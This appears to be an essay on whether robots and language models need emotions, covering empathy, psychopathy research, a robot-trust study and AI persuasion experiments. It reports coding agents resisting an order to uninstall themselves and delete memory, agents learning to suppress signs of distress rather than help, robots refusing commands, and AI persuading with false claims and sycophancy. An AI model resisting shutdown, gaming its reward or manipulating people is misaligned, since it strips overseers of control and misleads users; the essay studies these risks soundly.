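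Empathy could also go wrong in the way that Metoyer's agents did. A robot rewarded for reducing the distress it detects may learn to prevent people from showing distress if that is easier than helping them. An empathetic agent might also ignore an order to stop because the person giving it was calm, since sharing people's distress is different from respecting their decisions.

Concern for others can be a reason to resist shutdown. In one of Zhang and colleagues' scenarios, a person asked a coding agent to uninstall itself and delete its memory. Agents resisted in 54% of runs when the memory included the only copy of a free clinic's notes, and in 10% when it didn't. Many people would want an agent to object then, but an agent that was wrong about who depended on it could be just as hard to stop.

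*The Law of Stop* recommends controls that do not depend on the agent's cooperation, such as permissions that limit what it can do and safeguards outside the system. A delivery robot, for example, could have a power switch that it cannot reach or disable. Its operators could also preserve its memory during a shutdown, so that it would lose less. They could then give it a need for energy and let it use that need to learn when to charge, because the switch would work whether or not the need was met.

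## Social competence: recognising emotion, showing it and having it

A robot can hurt people by how it treats them even if they can switch it off. In *The Affect Dilemma for Artificial Agents*, Scheutz imagines a robot that helps an elderly woman out of bed while she is in pain. The robot may need to recognise her pain, and it should respond appropriately, for instance by slowing down and showing sympathy. It needs affect of its own to deal with people only if recognising emotion or responding to it depends on having it. Such affect could be a state that gets worse when the woman is hurt.

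Researchers mostly study these abilities separately. Of the 298 studies that *Intelligent Agents with Emotional Intelligence* covers, 32% are about understanding people's emotions, 30% are about expressing emotion, and 25% are about how an agent could generate emotional states and use them.

### Using oneself as a model

One reason to think that recognising emotions depends on having them is that people partly understand others by using themselves as a model. To predict how a friend will take bad news, someone might imagine receiving it. Edelson (1986), in *Can a System Be Intelligent if It Never Gives a Damn?*, suggested that a machine as good at this as we are would probably contain a "model human" with motives and emotions. But Edelson thought that the machine itself would not need motives or emotions. It could use the model to predict how the friend would feel, without sharing the feeling.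 Edelson called this a relief, because we might prefer a machine without emotions.

This works only if the system can model an emotion without being influenced by it. A novelist can work out what a jealous character would do without becoming jealous, but language models seem to separate modelling an emotion from being influenced by it less clearly. Claude uses the same emotion vectors for other people as for its own character, and strengthening one of these vectors changes its decisions. A machine that models people well may therefore end up with emotion-like states that influence it, as a by-product of how it was built.

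Yoshida and Man's agents learned to read a partner's expressions by studying their own, which is a simple case of self-modelling. An agent that learns this way needs internal states like the ones it is trying to recognise. But a machine can also learn from recordings of people who have reported how they felt, as a doctor can learn the signs of a disease without having had it.

In the 2002 paper, Scheutz accepted that an agent could assess human emotions without having any. *The Affect Dilemma* goes further, describing a program that measures a user's breathing and skin conductance and adjusts the level of detail on the screen to match. If the program has learned that people with certain readings prefer a simpler screen, it can help a frustrated user without representing frustration.

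There is some evidence that people's understanding of others depends on their own emotions. Burghart, Sahm and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding empathy deficits and emotion dysregulation in psychopathy*, gave questionnaires to 315 members of the public and 50 patients in a forensic hospital, which treats people who have committed crimes. In both groups, people with more psychopathic traits reported less empathy. Difficulty identifying and describing their own feelings statistically explained part of this link. One would expect this if people use their own feelings to interpret other people's.

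However, everyone answered all the questionnaires at about the same time, so the study cannot show cause and effect. People may also misjudge their own empathy. The patients reported far more psychopathic traits than the public did, but not significantly less empathy once the researchers accounted for age, sex and education.

Tests of recognition give less support to the idea that recognising an emotion usually involves feeling it. If it did, people who tend to share others' emotions should be better at recognising facial expressions. *Facial emotion recognition, empathy & psychopathic traits* reports that they are not consistently better. People who are good at taking another person's perspective are slightly better, across 38 studies of 13,082 people.

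### Understanding without concern

People with psychopathy lack remorse, have shallow emotions and tend to manipulate others. A common theory is that they understand other people's feelings but do not share them, which would explain how they can be both charming and cruel.

*The Influence of Psychopathy on Incarcerated Inmates' Cognitive Empathy* tested inmates with the Reading the Mind in the Eyes Test, in which people judge what someone is thinking or feeling from a photograph of their eyes. The inmates' scores were almost uncorrelated with their overall psychopathy (0.09) and with the part of the psychopathy scale that measures emotional deficits (−0.01).

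Other evidence suggests that people with psychopathy are also partly impaired in understanding emotions. Burghart and colleagues cite two meta-analyses that found deficits in both understanding and sharing emotions, with slightly larger deficits in sharing. *The relationship between psychopathy and autism* adds that people with psychopathy are thought to have trouble recognising fear and sadness, the emotions that would most often show them they were hurting someone.

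People with psychopathy may also be able to understand others' feelings better than they usually do. *Cognitive Empathy in Subtypes of Antisocial Individuals* describes an experiment in which Meffert and colleagues scanned people's brains while they watched a hand being hurt, and again while they felt the same pain themselves. When people with psychopathy simply watched, their brain activity resembled their response to real pain less than it did in other people. When the researchers told them to imagine what the person was feeling, the difference disappeared. This suggests they can simulate another person's pain but don't do so spontaneously, though brain activity alone is weak evidence of what someone understands.

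If that is right, concern helps people partly by making them pay attention. An engineer could get the same result by programming the care robot to check the woman's face every second. Psychopathy is good evidence that someone can understand much of what others feel without caring about it. It does not show that a machine with no affect could understand people, because people with psychopathy have some emotions and plenty of motives.

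Christov-Moore, Reggente and colleagues (2023) argue in *Preventing antisocial robots* that engineers have concentrated on machines that infer people's feelings or act sympathetically and have neglected affect, and that this neglect encourages sociopathic behaviour in AI. They conclude that preventing such behaviour requires machines that are themselves vulnerable and fully empathic. Damasio, a co-author of the paper, explains in Crable's article *Can we prevent AI from acting like a sociopath?* that such a machine would have to act as if whatever harmed or helped people were also happening to it.

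Yoshida and Man's simulations support the claim that understanding another's state is not enough. Agents that learned to read a trapped partner's state but did not share its needs kept the pair alive for about 350 steps, compared with about 2,600 for agents that also shared its needs.

But the agents that failed lacked a motive to help, and vulnerability is only one way to supply it. Suppose a robot runs on mains power and has no needs, and its designers score it only on its partner's:

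drive = partner's drive

With the drives from Yoshida and Man's simplest experiment, this robot would improve its score by 2.95 whenever it fed a hungry partner. It would therefore learn to feed the partner, although it could never be hungry itself. Its preference counts as affect in the widest sense, but the robot does not need to share anyone's distress. It is harder to write a score for human welfare that the robot cannot raise in some harmful way, and the same problem would arise with a vulnerable robot.

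The comparison with sociopaths also leaves out their motives. Sociopaths often exploit people for money or status, and a machine that pursues neither has less reason to. But if its operator gives it a goal such as selling insurance, an indifferent machine could still treat people's feelings as a means of making the sale.

### Showing emotion at the right time

Scheutz accepts that a robot could express sympathy for the woman in pain without having any. He argues that the difficulty is to keep showing emotions whenever a person would. A shallow design uses rules that connect what the robot perceives directly to what it does, such as "if the patient winces, look sorry". No list of such rules covers every case, and when the robot responds wrongly, people may find its behaviour eerie or hurtful.

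Suppose the robot hurts the woman's shoulder at nine o'clock and apologises. When it returns at ten, she pulls away. She is not wincing, so the rule does not apply and the robot greets her cheerfully. A lasting state of concern would keep the robot gentle with her, but so would a note in its memory that it had hurt her left shoulder, and the note would also let it avoid that side. The example shows that the robot needs an internal record of what has happened, but not that the record has to be an emotion.

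Language models have made Scheutz's claim harder to defend. They have learned when people express sympathy, embarrassment or delight from an enormous amount of human writing, so they do not rely on a list of rules. But their emotion vectors may help them respond appropriately, so they do not clearly refute the claim. A direct test would be to remove those vectors and ask people whether the model's replies still suit the situation.

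A much simpler machine has shown how far displays can go without anything behind them. Hamacher, Bianchi-Berthouze and colleagues (2016), in *Believing in BERT*, asked 21 people to make a pretend omelette with a humanoid robot that handed them polystyrene eggs. Everyone worked with three versions of the robot and then chose one for a job as a kitchen assistant:

| Version | Behaviour | Chosen by |
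|---|---|---|
| A | Silent, made no mistakes | 6 |
| B | Silent, dropped an egg and tried another way of handing it over | 0 |
| C | Dropped an egg too, but could talk, looked sad, apologised and warned that it would try something different | 15 |

Most people preferred C although it dropped an egg and took about 50% longer than the others. They trusted C more than B, which made the same mistake. Average trust was almost the same for C (2.66 out of 5) and A (2.57).

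The 15 to 6 preference for C over A could be due to chance. If everyone had chosen between the two by tossing a coin, a split at least that uneven would happen about 8% of the time. C was also the only version that could speak. It asked people whether they were ready for each egg, and several said they liked knowing what was going on. A robot that talked in a neutral voice and never looked sad might have been just as popular, but Hamacher and colleagues did not test one.

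The sad face affected some people, though. At the end, C asked whether it had got the job. One woman said yes and then chose A on the questionnaire. A man who felt bad about saying no thought C looked sad at his answer, although its face had not changed. Another participant wrote "emotional blackmail" in his notes. C was following a script, so it felt no disappointment.

Expressed emotion can also make people more willing to accept a robot's decisions. In experiments by Scheutz and colleagues, robots could refuse commands that did not serve the team's goal. People accepted this partly because the robots gave reasons and partly because their voices expressed affect. This might help a robot equally whether its refusal was right or wrong.

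### How well language models persuade people

The experiments with robots were short and used simple scripts. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) tested language models on a harder social task, changing people's minds in conversation. Their four experiments included 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people.

In the first three, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a human or an AI, and rated it again. The researchers compared the change with the effect of chatting to an AI about something unrelated. The conversations in the first experiment typically lasted 14 minutes. The AI had a larger effect than every group of people it competed against:

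| Human persuaders | Their average effect (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The debaters helped choose the topics and spent about eight hours preparing. Forty-three of them later practised against the AI and saw what it would have said in their past conversations, but the AI still beat them by 4.1 points.

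In the fourth experiment, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Compared with people who had chatted about something unrelated, those who had talked to one of 18 professional canvassers gave 6.6 pence more on average, and those who had talked to Claude Opus 4.6 gave 21.3 pence more. The canvassers came from a firm that had raised over £800,000 for the same charity.

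People also rated Claude as more empathetic than the professional canvassers and more enjoyable to talk to. These ratings may partly reflect a good overall impression, because people also rated Claude higher on every question about how it had tried to persuade them.

Part of this impression comes from how much and how quickly the AI writes. In the earlier experiments, its replies averaged 294 words and appeared almost instantly, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54 words. When the researchers made the AI write about as briefly and slowly as the debaters, people's sense of being understood fell by 6.8 points out of 100 and their enjoyment by 6.4, but they rated the AI 7.5 points more human-like. The researchers had not reduced the AI's affect, so feeling understood must depend partly on other things, such as a full and prompt answer.

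The length limit also removed the AI's advantage in persuasion, so that it did no better than the coached debaters. Its factual claims fell from about 37 to 12 per conversation, and across all the groups, those that made more claims tended to persuade people more. Human persuaders who said they relied mainly on stories, shared values or careful listening did no better than those who relied on facts. The AI therefore seems to have won mostly by supplying more information, and the experiments give little reason to think it needed emotions to do so.

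### Influencing people and treating them well

Persuasion is one form of social competence, but a fraudster can be good at it. Treating someone well means acting in their interests and being honest with them, and the person may be unable to tell whether someone is doing so. In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, false claims persuaded people about as well as true ones. The share of a persuader's claims that were false had almost no correlation (0.05) with people's sense that the persuader had lied or made things up.

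A warm model does not reliably treat people well either. Steering Claude towards "loving" made it more sycophantic, and training alone can create a similar problem. Li and colleagues point out that a model trained on people's ratings learns which comforting phrases they like, but gets no feedback on whether the comfort helped.

*The compassion illusion* reports that chatbots can reduce loneliness and that users often describe them as safe and non-judgmental. Feeling less lonely is a real benefit even if the chatbot has no compassion. But a chatbot could also keep a lonely person talking for hours when calling a friend would be better for them, and they might still rate the conversation highly.

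To find out whether a machine treats people well, researchers would have to follow what happens to those people afterwards. They could check whether the woman has less pain after a month with the robot, or whether donors are still glad they gave once they know which claims were false. Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again in September 2026, but only to see whether the persuasion had lasted. Five to ten months after the conversations about policy, the AI's effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. After four and a half months, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new decision about donating.

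Having its own affect might give a machine a reason to care about these outcomes, but only if it was the right kind of affect, and not greed or resentment, for example. Scheutz thinks that empathy and other social emotions could help a robot make ethical decisions when it doesn't have time to work out every consequence, but says that affect is neither necessary nor sufficient for this. A robot could reach the right decision by reasoning, and a robot with emotions could put its own feelings first.

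### The affect dilemma

Scheutz thinks that engineers have moral reasons both to build affect into artificial agents and to leave it out. If the care robot ignores the woman's pain, she may conclude that it doesn't care, because people read a blank face as indifference. So it should respond to her emotions. But it can do this either by pretending to have affect or by really having it, and Scheutz argues that both could cause harm even when the robot's social behaviour is good:

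| | If the robot behaves unsuitably | If the robot behaves suitably |
|---|---|---|
| Pretended affect | It confuses or hurts people | People become attached to a machine that feels nothing for them and could exploit them |
| Real affect | It and the people around it misread each other, and both may be hurt | It can suffer as people do |

Li and colleagues report Sherry Turkle's similar warning that emotional robots offer "companionship without friendship" and may lead people to forget the value of real relationships.

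Scheutz concludes that real affect is the lesser evil. He doubts that designers can stop people from becoming attached to robots, since people become attached even to robot vacuum cleaners. Real affect would at least allow the attachment to be mutual. A robot that could suffer from unrequited love, for example, would put itself at risk if it played with someone's affections. He also argues that affect saves resources and that complex robots will have some emotions anyway. He acknowledges that real affect exchanges some human suffering for possible machine suffering, and compares building such robots to having children, who may also suffer.

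The main objection is that this would create new victims to protect people from a lesser harm. Parents have one child at a time and usually love it, whereas a factory could make a million copies of a robot before anyone realised it was miserable. *Artificial consciousness* describes a proposal to suspend research on conscious machines until 2050 because they might suffer, and mentions researchers who have discussed whether a machine could be conscious without suffering. Such a machine would avoid the objection but lack the capacity for suffering that Scheutz relies on to prevent one-sided relationships.

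It is also doubtful whether real affect would protect people. Humans have real emotions and still exploit those who love them. A robot might be fond of its owner's daughter but indifferent to its owner, or it might feel guilty about selling things to a lonely man and do it anyway because its manufacturer gave it that goal.

A robot could also recognise people's emotions and respond helpfully while making clear that it has no feelings. It could tell the woman, "That looked painful, so I'll go more slowly," without looking sad. In seven of the survey responses (8.3%) reported in *Human preferences for cognitive and emotional capabilities in robots*, people asked for roughly this combination. One person wanted something like "a more advanced personal assistant" that could reason about emotions but had no feelings or desires. This is a small number, but it suggests that at least some people would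 not assume that a robot without feelings was uncaring.

Scheutz would probably reply that people will get attached to this robot too. The participants who felt sorry for BERT knew it was a robot, so telling people the truth may not be enough. But BERT had an exaggerated sad face and asked them for a job. A robot that never appeared to need anything from people might give them less reason to feel sorry for it. Researchers could test this by comparing the two robots over several months.

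The risk of suffering may also be smaller than the dilemma suggests. By Scheutz's earlier distinction, a robot could have emotions without the self-monitoring that feelings require. Scheutz may be right that an agent with human-like self-awareness would inevitably be aware of its affective states, but a robot does not obviously need such self-awareness to notice that someone is in pain and lift them more gently.
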